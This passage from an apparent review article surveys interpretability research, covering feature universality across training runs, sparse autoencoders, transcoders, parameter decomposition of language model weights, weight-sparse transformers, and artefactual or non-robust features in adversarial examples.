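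To illustrate the idea, Pascanu and colleagues trained a small network on three versions of a digit task in turn, each with the pixels in a different order. From the same starting weights, the network trained with Shampoo used fewer directions in its hidden layer and forgot less of the earlier versions. This result fits their explanation but doesn't show that using fewer directions caused the network to forget less. They describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method.

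### Same output, different methods

Networks A and B give different outputs for some inputs. Two networks can also give the same output for every input but compute it differently. Modular addition is a convenient example because it has few enough inputs to check them all. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed treats the two numbers as angles on a circle and adds them using products of sines and cosines. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) cites studies of small models which found that several algorithms exist for the same task.

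Simple geometry shows what another method could look like. Instead of multiplying, a network could add the two positions:

cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)

sin(wa) + sin(wb) = 2cos(w(a − b)/2) · sin(w(a + b)/2)

Adding the positions of 8 and 7 on the 12-hour dial as vectors gives a direction halfway between them, at 225 degrees, and doubling this angle gives 3 o'clock, as before. The positions of 2 and 1 add to a direction of 45 degrees, which also doubles to 3 o'clock. But 10 and 4 are on opposite sides of the dial, so their positions cancel out and leave no direction to double. A network that used this method would need other frequencies to handle such pairs, and its confidence at any one frequency would depend on the gap between the two numbers. The product method doesn't have this problem. Two networks could therefore both answer every sum correctly, even though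 a list of one network's features would describe the other badly.

Even networks that use the same method can differ in detail. He and colleagues found that a unit's random starting weights influence which frequency it ends up with, so another seed can produce the same kind of wave at a different frequency. Whether the two waves count as the same feature depends on whether the feature's description includes its frequency.

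### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a more striking example of two networks that produce the same output but differ internally. Its networks take a pixel's position and output its color, so running a network over all positions draws a picture. Each hidden unit's activations over all positions also form a picture, which makes the whole calculation visible.

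One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing the parents of each new generation. Random mutations changed the networks' weights and added units and connections. Over many generations, users arrived at a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote it as an ordinary layered network without changing what it computes. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to reproduce the picture, and the two skulls look identical.

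In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and later units correspond to parts such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's hidden units show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only in the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could alter the skull in an orderly way, such as opening its mouth or making it wink, whereas changing one in the trained network distorted the picture without any clear meaning.

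Kumar and colleagues propose that conventional training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". In a fractured representation, the network handles one idea in several separate pieces, such as a different calculation for each side of a symmetric face. In an entangled representation, things that should be independent affect each other. For example, changing a person's hair color in a picture also changes the plants behind them. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same problem, and that it makes them worse at generalizing, creating new things and continuing to learn.

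The skull shows that the output alone doesn't determine how a network works inside. It also shows that networks can have weights with a recognisable meaning, although gradient descent did not find such weights here. It is much weaker evidence about large models, because the task is to reproduce one picture, and the pixels of one skull give little reason to treat symmetry as a rule. A network that had to draw thousands of different faces would gain more from calculating their shared structure once.

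The two networks also differed in more than the learning algorithm. Picbreeder's users chose pictures over many generations, which favoured networks whose mutations led to interesting new pictures. The second network only had to match the final picture. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the cause may be training towards a single fixed target rather than gradient descent itself, and say that other methods with such a target would probably have the same problem.

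Kumar and colleagues argue that the trained network's units are unlikely to be mixtures of orderly features that a rotation of the activations would reveal, because the patches contain too much fine, irregular detail. They still found disorder when they looked at the main directions of variation instead of single units. When they changed many weights at once in random directions, the evolved skull varied in meaningful ways, but the trained one did not. These checks make a simple rotation unlikely to work, but they don't rule out every other way of finding order in the trained network.

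For language models, the evidence is mostly indirect. In one example, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts but failed three times with chickens, ducks and geese. Separate mechanisms for the two sums could cause this, but so could a single mechanism that handles some words less reliably. GPT-3 is also an old model, and Kumar and colleagues note that such signs can disappear as models grow. They argue that the internal problem could remain even then, which makes the hypothesis hard to test from behaviour alone.

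### How many units recur in language models?

Language models allow a more direct comparison, because researchers have trained several copies of the same model with different seeds. Gurnee and colleagues studied two sizes of the early language model GPT-2, with five copies of each. For every unit in one copy, they found the unit in each other copy whose activations were most correlated with it over 100 million tokens. They subtracted the best correlation with random mixtures of units, since some unit will correlate fairly well by chance. They called a unit universal if this difference, averaged over the other four copies, was above 0.5.

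Only 1,253 of the 98,304 units in the medium-sized model passed, or about 1.3%, compared with 4.2% in the small model. The universal units usually had a clear meaning. Some responded to words that begin with a particular letter, one to tokens just after a comma, and another to medical texts. They were also inactive most of the time, as expected of units that each detect one fairly rare property.

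The share of units counted as universal depends heavily on the cut-off. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison for the small model at three points in training, but compared one pair of copies at a time. At the last point, 5.7% of units were universal with a cut-off of 0.5, compared with 11.3% at 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6. The share grew during training at every cut-off.

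Nandan and colleagues also report that setting the universal units to zero changed the model's predictions far more than doing the same to the others. This would mean that the predictions depend heavily on the few shared units. They also report that removing all the non-universal units, about 94% of the total, had little effect. That would be remarkable, and it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

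Two networks may share many features even if few of their units match. If one network stores a feature on a single unit and another spreads it over ten, no pair of units will match well. The low percentages are therefore poor evidence that the networks' features differ, though they are good evidence that individual units do. Gurnee and colleagues cite work in which image networks learned the same small sets of directions without having the same individual units. Sparse autoencoders also find similar features in different language models, according to research cited by Nandan and colleagues, though the autoencoders' own results vary with their seeds.

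### Shared features in image networks

Image networks have the clearest examples of recurring features. Gurnee and colleagues note in their review that the curve units and high-low frequency detectors Olah and colleagues described in GoogLeNet also appear in other vision models. Early layers seem especially similar, even between networks that Kornblith and colleagues trained with different losses. A likely reason is that edges and curves are useful for almost any task involving photographs. Torralba and Weiss's theory is consistent with this, since it derives a network's best filters from the statistics of the images and their augmentations.

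But early layers don't always converge. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, trained image classifiers for up to 4,000 passes through the data, long after the networks had fitted every training example. In sufficiently wide convolutional networks trained with Adam, the first layer ended up more similar to its random starting state than to its state at the best point for early stopping. This did not happen with SGD or in vision transformers. Sharon and Dar traced the effect to the way Adam divides each gradient by its typical size. They compared the first layer with its own earlier states, not with another network's first layer, but a layer that stays close to its random start is unlikely to have learned filters that all networks share.

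### When equal predictions force similar features

For the last hidden layer of a language model, a short calculation shows when two networks must have the same features in a limited sense. Let f(x) be the activations of that layer after a text x, and let g(y) be the output weights for a token y. The model's probability for y as the next token is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Comparing y with some fixed token y₀ gives

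log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

Now suppose a second network with a layer of the same width d has activations f′ and output weights g′, and gives exactly the same probabilities for every text and token. The right-hand sides must then be equal for every y. Choosing d tokens gives d linear equations. If the d weight differences are independent of one another in both networks, the equations have the solution

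f′(x) = Mf(x)

where M is a fixed matrix that is the same for every text. Any property that a linear readout can recover from one network's last layer can therefore be recovered from the other's too.

The result doesn't match up individual units, since M can mix them in any way, and it doesn't cover earlier layers. It also requires exactly equal probabilities, which separately trained networks never have. Small differences in probability can matter a lot because the equations use logarithms. If one network gives a token a probability of 0.00001 and another gives it 0.000001, their losses on typical text will hardly differ, but the left-hand side will differ by 2.3. So two networks with nearly the same loss may have representations that differ more than the theorem suggests.

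### Do capable networks converge?

In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if they have different designs or train on different kinds of data. For example, an image network and a language model would both represent cats as more similar to dogs than to cars, because both learn about the same world.

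To test such claims, researchers usually calculate how similar a network's activations are for each pair of inputs, do the same for another network, and check whether the two sets of similarities agree. This avoids having to match units between the networks. Theiss and colleagues cite several studies that found common representations across tasks, designs and kinds of data, including Wolfram and Schein (2025), who found similar activations at similar depths in language models of different designs. They also cite studies in which networks of the same design still differed from one another.

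One explanation for convergence is that harder tasks have fewer solutions. A network that has to do many things well would have few ways to represent the world. Theiss and colleagues object that this argument leaves out the size of the network. Larger networks have more ways to compute the same function, so if networks grow along with their tasks, the number of possible solutions need not shrink.

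This freedom can change how similar a network's activations are for two inputs. Network B's hidden activations are (1, 0) for the input (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the input (0, 1), so their similarity, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, is 0. Adding a third unit, 10 · max(0, x₁ + x₂), with an outgoing weight of 0 leaves the output the same for every input, but the activations become (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10), and their similarity rises to 0.99. Theiss and colleagues prove that in a sufficiently wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, changes of this kind can make the similarities agree almost perfectly with those of any other ReLU network on the same inputs, even one that computes a completely different function.

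The proof doesn't show which of the possible networks training produces. Theiss and colleagues also show that the freedom can disappear if, among all the networks that compute the same function, only those with the smallest sum of squared weights are allowed. This would remove the useless third unit and, under certain conditions, leave only one pattern of similarities. Weight decay favors smaller weights, so it could help explain why real networks resemble each other more than they have to. If so, networks would converge partly because of how people train them, and not only because of the world they learn about.

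Similarity scores can also give too much weight to simple features. In experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, a network that had learned an easy and a hard feature looked almost the same as one that had learned only the easy one. Two large models could likewise represent the same prominent features of their inputs but differ in the subtler ones. Training on the same data doesn't guarantee a high score either, as Luthra and colleagues found when they trained networks on the same images with different losses.

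A stricter test joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a linear layer. If the combined network still works, the second network's later layers can use what the first one's early layers provide. Gurnee and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which this worked with minimal loss of performance. The useless third unit isn't a problem for this test, because the linear layer can ignore it. But the test would also succeed if the first network provided extra information that the second had never learned, so researchers need to test both directions.

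## Can the weights be made readable?

Researchers have made weights partly readable by rewriting a trained network's weights as a sum of simpler parts, or by training a network under constraints that leave it with few enough connections to follow. Both approaches have produced weights whose roles can be described in small language models, but both require a lot of computation. The more common methods, sparse autoencoders and transcoders, describe activations instead of weights.

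### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the overlapping directions in which a layer stores features, using only the layer's activations x. Its encoder computes a value for each direction on its list, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from these values:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction, eᵢ and bᵢ determine when it becomes active, and c is a constant. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, training minimises

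|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases the loss when directions are active, so most values end up at zero.

In the earlier example of three colors stored in two dimensions, full green is (−0.5, 0.87). A bias-free autoencoder whose directions match the three colors computes 1 for green and −0.5 for red and blue, and its ReLU sets the negative values to zero. The autoencoder thus recovers a single color from two units that each respond to several colors.

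People or a language model label the directions afterwards by examining the inputs that activate them. Templeton and colleagues found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge that was active on both text and pictures, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. Their autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the layer's activations. In the largest one, about 65% of the 34 million directions were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

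The autoencoder's loss affects which directions it finds. Suppose a layer stores "red" and "circle" at right angles, each with a value of 1. The sparsity penalty for a red circle is 2λ if the autoencoder uses both directions, but only 1.41λ if it uses a single direction halfway between them. If red circles are common, training may add a "red circle" direction even though the network handles color and shape separately.

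The reconstruction term can also mislead, because it rewards accuracy wherever activations vary a lot, even if the variation doesn't affect the output. Shi and colleagues describe an autoencoder that used 593 directions for a cluster around one high-variance direction. Removing that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. Another autoencoder, which was also trained to preserve the model's output and later activations, used only two directions for the cluster.

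Even a perfect autoencoder would describe only activations. Finding a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge shows that a layer carries information about the bridge, but it doesn't show which weights produced that information or how later weights use it.

### Transcoders

A transcoder comes closer to describing the computation. A transformer's attention layers alternate with ordinary layers of units, called MLP layers. A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder as a sparse autoencoder, but it uses an MLP layer's input x to predict that layer's output:

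|MLP(x) − ŷ|² + sparsity penalty

If transcoders replace two MLP layers, the direct contribution of direction i in the earlier layer to direction j in the later one is

fᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Only fᵢ depends on the network's input, so the fixed product dᵢ · eⱼ acts like a weight between two features. If the product is 0.5 and fᵢ is 2, direction i adds 1 to the input of direction j.

But this weight belongs to the transcoder, and Shi and colleagues stress that it applies to the original network only insofar as the transcoder imitates the MLP layer well. The transcoder may also reach the same output by a different method. In one study of how a language model adds numbers, each sum had its own direction, like an entry in a lookup table, but the network itself may add differently. The calculation also takes as given how much information the attention layers pass between tokens.

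### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition works directly on the network's weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, work from the company Goodfire and its collaborators, write each grid of weights W as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix, a grid in which every entry is an entry of u times an entry of v. Given activations x, it outputs (v · x)u, which adds u to the output in proportion to how strongly x points along v. Δ is the remainder, so the terms and Δ add up exactly to the original weights.

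The weights alone don't determine how to split them. Suppose W has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). Two ways to write it as a sum of two parts are:

| | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Split A | u = (3, 1), v = (1, 0) | u = (1, 3), v = (0, 1) |
| Split B | u = (2, 2), v = (1, 1) | u = (1, −1), v = (1, −1) |

For the input (1, 0), split A needs only its first part to produce the output (3, 1), while split B needs both. For the input (1, 1), split B needs only its first part to produce (4, 4), while split A needs both. So which split is simpler depends on which activations occur in the network.

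Bushnaq and colleagues look for a split in which few parts matter on any input. A helper network estimates the importance g of every part at every token, from 0 to 1, and a penalty pushes these values down. The researchers then change how much of each part the network keeps:

share kept = g + (1 − g)r

where r is between 0 and 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays whole, and a part with an importance of 0 can be kept, weakened or removed. In some runs the values of r are random. In others, the researchers use gradient steps to search for the values that change the network's predictions most. Training adjusts the parts and their importances to keep both kinds of change small.

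To see why the parts must be removable in any combination, suppose someone writes a weight of 1 as 1 + 1 − 1 and declares only the first part important. This split passes a test that removes all unimportant parts at once, because removing the other two together leaves the weight at 1. But removing only the third part gives 2, and removing only the second gives 0. The same trick could produce a decomposition with a separate part for every training text, which would reproduce the network's outputs without describing how the network computes them.

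Finally, each part should do only one thing. The rank-one form helps but does not guarantee this, because two operations that read different directions v₁ and v₂ but write the same direction u add up to u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, which is still rank-one. The researchers therefore add a penalty of roughly n · log₂(1 + n) for a part that matters at n tokens. The penalty is about 1,530 for one part that matters at 200 tokens, but about 1,332 in total for two parts that matter at 100 tokens each, so training favours separating the two operations.

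### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained on a large general collection of text. They split 24 weight matrices into parts, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens into activations and back. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 possible parts, and an average of 205 mattered at each token.

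The next table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts in place. The last column gives the fraction of its original training that the model had completed when it predicted text equally well.

| Weights in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important parts and random shares of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
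| Important parts only | 2.94 | 12% |

All the parts together almost reproduce the model, but the important ones alone lose much of the improvement the model made late in training. At equal sparsity, the decomposition preserved the model's loss better than transcoders trained in the usual way. This advantage disappeared when the researchers also trained the transcoders to match the model's output.

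Many parts have roles that people can describe. In the second attention layer, for example, one part responds to "it" and another to words such as "and", "or" and "but". Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and most parts span more than one. One pair of parts directs attention to the most recent tokens in several heads. When the researchers removed one of the pair, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head where it had been strong.

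A part's effect can still depend on other parts. For example, one part responds strongly to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but its signal is multiplied by those of parts that respond to an earlier "it", "there" or "here". It therefore usually has an effect only after those words, as in "it is" but not "he is".

### The princess lost her crown

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the parts responsible, Bushnaq and colleagues lowered the importance values as far as they could while still predicting this word well. Even with random and harmful removals, 150 parts remained. The researchers used gradients to estimate each part's direct influence on the others, and traced the two strongest routes back from the output.

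The first route starts at "princess". Two parts in the first MLP layer respond to the word, and attention in the last layer carries their signal to "lost", where another part raises the probability of "her". Removing that part from the full model makes "his" the most likely next word. The second route starts at "lost" and passes through MLP parts that respond to verbs and raise the probability of a pronoun. One of the parts that respond to "princess" still appears to be polysemantic, since it matters for women's names but also in a range of unrelated contexts.

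A weaker test, which removes all unimportant parts at once, left only six parts, almost exactly those on the two routes. Alone, these give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model does. But when the researchers brought back the other parts in a harmful combination, the probability fell below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the 150-part version. The six parts are enough to produce the answer but don't suppress other routes that lead to different words. Bushnaq and colleagues think many published circuits have the same problem, because researchers often find them by removing everything else at once.

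The sentence about a prince who lost "his" crown shares 95 of the 150 parts with the princess sentence. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only the six main parts from the prince sentence, the model predicted "his". This suggests that "his" is the default unless the text indicates a woman.

The influences in such a diagram are numbers for a particular sentence. They show how strongly one part affects another, but not the rule for how the two interact, so a reader cannot calculate the model's output from the diagram alone.

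### Editing the weights by hand

If a part has a known role, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found six parts in one matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in :), but hardly to colons elsewhere. They replaced the output direction u of one of these parts with a direction that raises the probability of the letter "o", leaving v unchanged. The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, :o.

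They compared this edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small correction to a weight matrix. With ten training examples, LoRA caused fewer side effects than the hand edit in the text around emoticons but more in other text. With 947 examples, it did better than the hand edit in both. The researchers say they chose the task because a few parts seemed to deal only with emoticons. The edit shows that a person can change behaviour through a readable piece of the weights, but not that this is the best way.

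### Do different runs find the same parts?

A decomposition starts from random values, so its results may depend on the seed. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reports how similar the parts of the four-layer model are across runs, with each part in one run matched to the most similar part in another. The average similarity was 0.48 for the output directions u and 0.51 for the input directions v, where 1 means the same direction. The best match among 1,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically score about 0.12, so the agreement is far better than chance, but still far from complete. The averages don't show whether most parts match moderately well or some match closely and others not at all.

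Agreement was stronger when Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed only what the same model needs to process two Python prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". Two runs with different seeds produced very similar parts, especially in their input directions. Decomposing the model for both prompts together gave 77 parts, 69 of which closely matched a part from decomposing it for one prompt alone.

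### Cheaper and larger decompositions

Vigouroux and Sharkey trace the method to two predecessors, both from 2025. Attribution-based parameter decomposition split a network into parts, each as large as the network itself. Stochastic parameter decomposition introduced rank-one parts and random removals. Bushnaq and colleagues added the search for harmful removals and the penalty on parts that matter too often.

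The targeted version reduces computation by explaining the model's behavior only on a chosen set of texts. Everything the model doesn't need for those texts stays in the remainder Δ, which is always present when the model processes other texts. For CSS, the code that controls how web pages look, Vigouroux and Sharkey found 1,638 parts using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model made of these parts alone predicted CSS much like the original but failed on English and on other programming languages.

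The researchers also rewired a larger, 12-layer model that normally completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". They chose two pairs of parts, each with one part specific to numpy and one specific to pandas, and swapped the output directions within each pair. The model then completed the numpy import with "pd" and the pandas import with "np", while its predictions for most other text hardly changed. This is good evidence that the researchers identified the parts' roles correctly, because training did not optimise for swaps and the researchers tried no other pairs. However, the task is easy because it involves short, memorised phrases.

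Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, took a different approach to larger models. They trained a sparse autoencoder and a weight decomposition together, so that each part of the weights is switched on by one feature in the activations. Training also compares the output of the parts with the output of the matrix they replace, so it doesn't need to measure the effect on the model's final output. This allowed them to analyse only one weight matrix in Qwen-3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters. The largest model they decomposed throughout was GPT-2 small.

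To test whether the parts were readable, they gave a language model four texts that activate one part and one text from another part, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. On Qwen-3-8B, the success rate was 57% for their method and 22% for the method of Bushnaq and colleagues. On GPT-2 small, the rates were 68% and 37%. The comparison may understate the older method, which needs careful tuning for each new model, but it is a reason not to assume that the four-layer model's results will carry over to larger models.

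*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, by Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), keeps the connections few by approximating a weight matrix as a product of two matrices that are mostly zeros:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a path that reads from a few activations and writes to a few others. The method can use the weights alone, but by default the researchers also use a small sample of activations to make the approximation most accurate for inputs that occur in practice. They report that the method needs less than 1% of the data used by transcoders and similar methods, and they tested it on single matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters. A path with few connections is easier to trace, but it may not have a simple meaning.

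### Training with few weights

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid untangling the weights after training. The researchers, at OpenAI, trained transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. During training they gradually reduced the share of weights they kept, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. With so few connections, each unit can read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many of them.

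Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close quoted text. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still did well when everything outside it was held at its average activation. Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss.

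The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes, such as units and attention channels, and nine connections, so it can be described in full. In the first MLP layer, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's signal to the place where the quotation must close.

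Another circuit let the researchers correctly predict one of the model's mistakes. The model detects whether a list is nested inside another by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. This average should weaken as the text gets longer, so the researchers expected the model to close very long nested lists incorrectly. It did, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

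Bushnaq and colleagues consider this kind of test, which fixes everything outside a circuit at its average, too lenient. The circuits may therefore leave out parts that normally matter. The factor of 16 also compares minimal circuits, not everything the two models do. Gao and colleagues ran the reverse test as well, and removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely harmed performance on the circuit's task.

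Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Removing more weights from a model of fixed size makes its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has simpler circuits and better predictions, but keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. Even in small sparse models, concepts in harder tasks spread over several units, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could describe only a minority of the nonzero weights.

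Researchers have tried to use sparse models to understand existing dense ones by connecting the two with bridges. They train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a bridge at each layer that translates activations from one to the other. Training requires that a calculation can start in one model and switch to the other at a bridge with little change in the predictions.

In one test, the dense model received text with an opening double quotation mark. Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark from double to single, then used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close with a single mark. A similar change to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary and come from small four-layer models.

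### Activation functions that favour single units

Instead of limiting the weights, one can choose an activation function that makes it costly to spread a feature over many units. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier attempt, *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), in which Elhage and colleagues trained models with an activation function based on the softmax. It multiplies each unit's input by that unit's share of the exponentials in its layer:

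output of unit i = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Suppose a layer has four units. If a feature produces the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0), the first unit's output is 3.79 and the others' are 0. If the same feature is spread evenly, as (2, 2, 2, 2), each output is only 0.5. Both inputs have a length of 4, but the outputs have lengths of 3.79 and 1. The function weakens features that are spread out, which creates an incentive during training to gather each feature on a single unit.

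This gives a layer preferred axes but no extra units, so it doesn't prevent superposition. Later layers can also use larger weights to make up for a weakened signal, so the incentive may not work.

Limiting weights and limiting activations can work together. Gao and colleagues allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point in their models to be nonzero. They found that sparse weights let them keep more activations nonzero before features became polysemantic.

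### Does a decomposition reflect the network or its own objective?

Any method that searches for simple parts will tend to return them, even if the network doesn't work that way. Gao and colleagues raise this concern about methods that first translate a network's activations into sparse features. The "red circle" example shows how this can happen. Shi and colleagues also note that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values still score well on several common tests. Cao and colleagues extend the concern to weights, since a matrix usually has many possible decompositions.

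Bushnaq and colleagues reply that their parts are only another way of writing the network's own weights. Every combination of parts is a set of weights the original design could have, whereas a transcoder has a different design and can compute things the original layer cannot. They also require that unimportant parts be removable in any combination, which rules out inventing a separate part for every text. As evidence, they report that when they varied the number of available parts from half to four times the usual number, the decomposition still used between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used more directions whenever more were available.

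The reply is a strong argument that the parts aren't invented, but it doesn't show that the decomposition is the only reasonable one, since splits A and B both use only the original weights. The choice between them depends on the penalties, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no reason to think their measures of simplicity are the best ones. The moderate agreement between seeds also suggests that the objective doesn't fully determine the decomposition.

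The safeguard against invented parts is incomplete. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination of removals, the model's predictions differed from the original ones by a KL divergence of 0.83, where 0 means no difference. After 160 steps the divergence was 25, which made the predictions useless. Some parts that the method classifies as unimportant can therefore matter a great deal in certain combinations.

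Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. Unused parts always interfere slightly, and a thorough enough search can combine these small effects until they change the output. They propose requiring robustness only to removals people would want to make in practice. This standard is reasonable for editing a model, but it leaves open how much robustness an explanation of the whole network needs.

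The explanation also depends on the helper network that estimates which parts matter. Based on the dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues give, this network has about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the model it helps explain. Nobody has made its weights readable. Researchers can check its estimates by removing parts, but they don't have a simple rule for when each part matters.

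The best answer to the objection is to test predictions that the objective did not reward. The numpy swap is one such test, because there is no particular reason to expect a decomposition that merely reproduced the original outputs to pass it. Sparse training avoids part of the problem, since people read the same weights that the model uses. The problem returns when researchers use a bridge to explain a dense model, because the sparse and dense models could produce matching activations in different ways. The failure on long lists suggests that the two models sometimes share a method, but researchers have traced that method only in the sparse model.

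## When is a learned feature an artefact of training?

A feature in a trained network may reflect noise in the sample, an artefact of the method, a regularity of one dataset, or a regularity of the phenomenon behind the data. Any of the four can lower the training loss, so learning alone doesn't show which one the feature reflects.

Suppose a network learns to recognise pneumonia on chest scans. A faint speck that happens to be more common among the sick patients in the sample is noise. If the network shrinks every scan before processing it, fine textures may turn into broad ripples that no patient's chest contains, and these ripples are an artefact of the method. If one hospital has sicker patients, a mark that identifies the hospital is a regularity of the dataset, but it won't help elsewhere. The shadow of fluid in an infected lung is a regularity of the phenomenon.

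When there are many properties to check, some will seem to predict the diagnosis because of noise. Suppose 1,000 yes-or-no properties have nothing to do with illness, and a sample contains 50 sick and 50 healthy patients. A typical property will match the diagnosis for about 50 patients, but about two of the 1,000 will match it for at least 65. On new patients, those two will match only about half the time. Testing on new scans from the same hospitals therefore exposes noise, but not ripples or hospital marks, because the new scans contain them too.

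### Artefacts that help prediction

Buckner (2020) argues in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that a strange feature can be an artefact, a pattern that arises when a method of processing interacts with the world. Debates about such features often miss this possibility because they assume that a pattern must be either signal or noise. A lens flare in a photograph is an artefact. A viewer can use it to tell where the light source is and how strong it is, but its shape depends on the lens and does not exist in the scene.

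Buckner gives another example from when he lived in Germany. Sunlight flickering through a forest on his cycling route reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. He had no auras anywhere else in Germany, so an aura was a perfect sign that he was in that forest on a sunny day, even though it was not a property of the forest.

Mathematics has a similar case, the Gibbs phenomenon. Suppose a signal jumps from −1 to 1 at x = 0, and someone approximates it with a sum of smooth waves:

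(4/π) · (sin x + sin 3x / 3 + sin 5x / 5 + …)

With five waves, the sum overshoots to a peak of 1.18, 18 degrees after the jump. With 125 waves, the peak is still 1.18 but only 0.7 degrees from the jump. The peak is a good guide to where the signal jumps, but it overestimates the signal's height.

For this reason, Buckner argues that what counts as an artefact depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to locate the jump can use the overshoot, while someone who wants the signal's height has to correct for it. Lens flares usually spoil a photograph, but the director J.J. Abrams put them into *Star Trek* on purpose. A viewer who mistook one for a weapon's beam would still be wrong. Where a pattern comes from is a matter of fact, whatever the purpose, and one needs to know it in order to use the pattern safely.

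A pattern isn't necessarily an artefact just because people can't recognise it. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to most humans. Buckner connects such unfamiliar patterns to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before a certain time and blue after it. Until that time, every green emerald fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". Goodman thought that people prefer "green" mainly out of habit. W.V. Quine replied that evolution shaped our sense of which things are alike, which gives us some reason to trust it. Neural networks have no such evolutionary history, so they may use patterns that are real but foreign to us, or patterns that later stop holding, as "grue" would.

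### Adversarial examples

The best-studied test case is the adversarial example, an input altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. In a well-known instance, a network labelled a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change that people can't see. Many adversarial examples also fool networks they weren't made for, often into giving the same wrong label. Researchers had first expected each example to work only on the network it was made for, as it would if that network had merely fitted noise.

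Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the altered images exploit patterns that really do predict the class. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With a label y of 1 or −1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0

and robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst possible small change δ to every input:

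average of the lowest y · f(x + δ) > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Ordinary training does not discourage such features, because the loss depends only on how well they predict.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes two ways a feature can be useful but non-robust. The first is an ensemble, which combines many weak clues. Suppose an image has 10,000 independent pixels that vary with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0.03 for dogs and −0.03 for cats. Guessing the animal from one pixel is right only 51% of the time, but guessing from the average of all the pixels is right 99.9% of the time. Lowering every pixel by 0.06 makes any network that uses this average classify a dog as a cat, although each pixel has changed by only a small fraction of its normal variation.

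The other kind, a containment, mixes a useful, robust feature r with a useless, fragile feature n:

f = 0.6r + 0.8n

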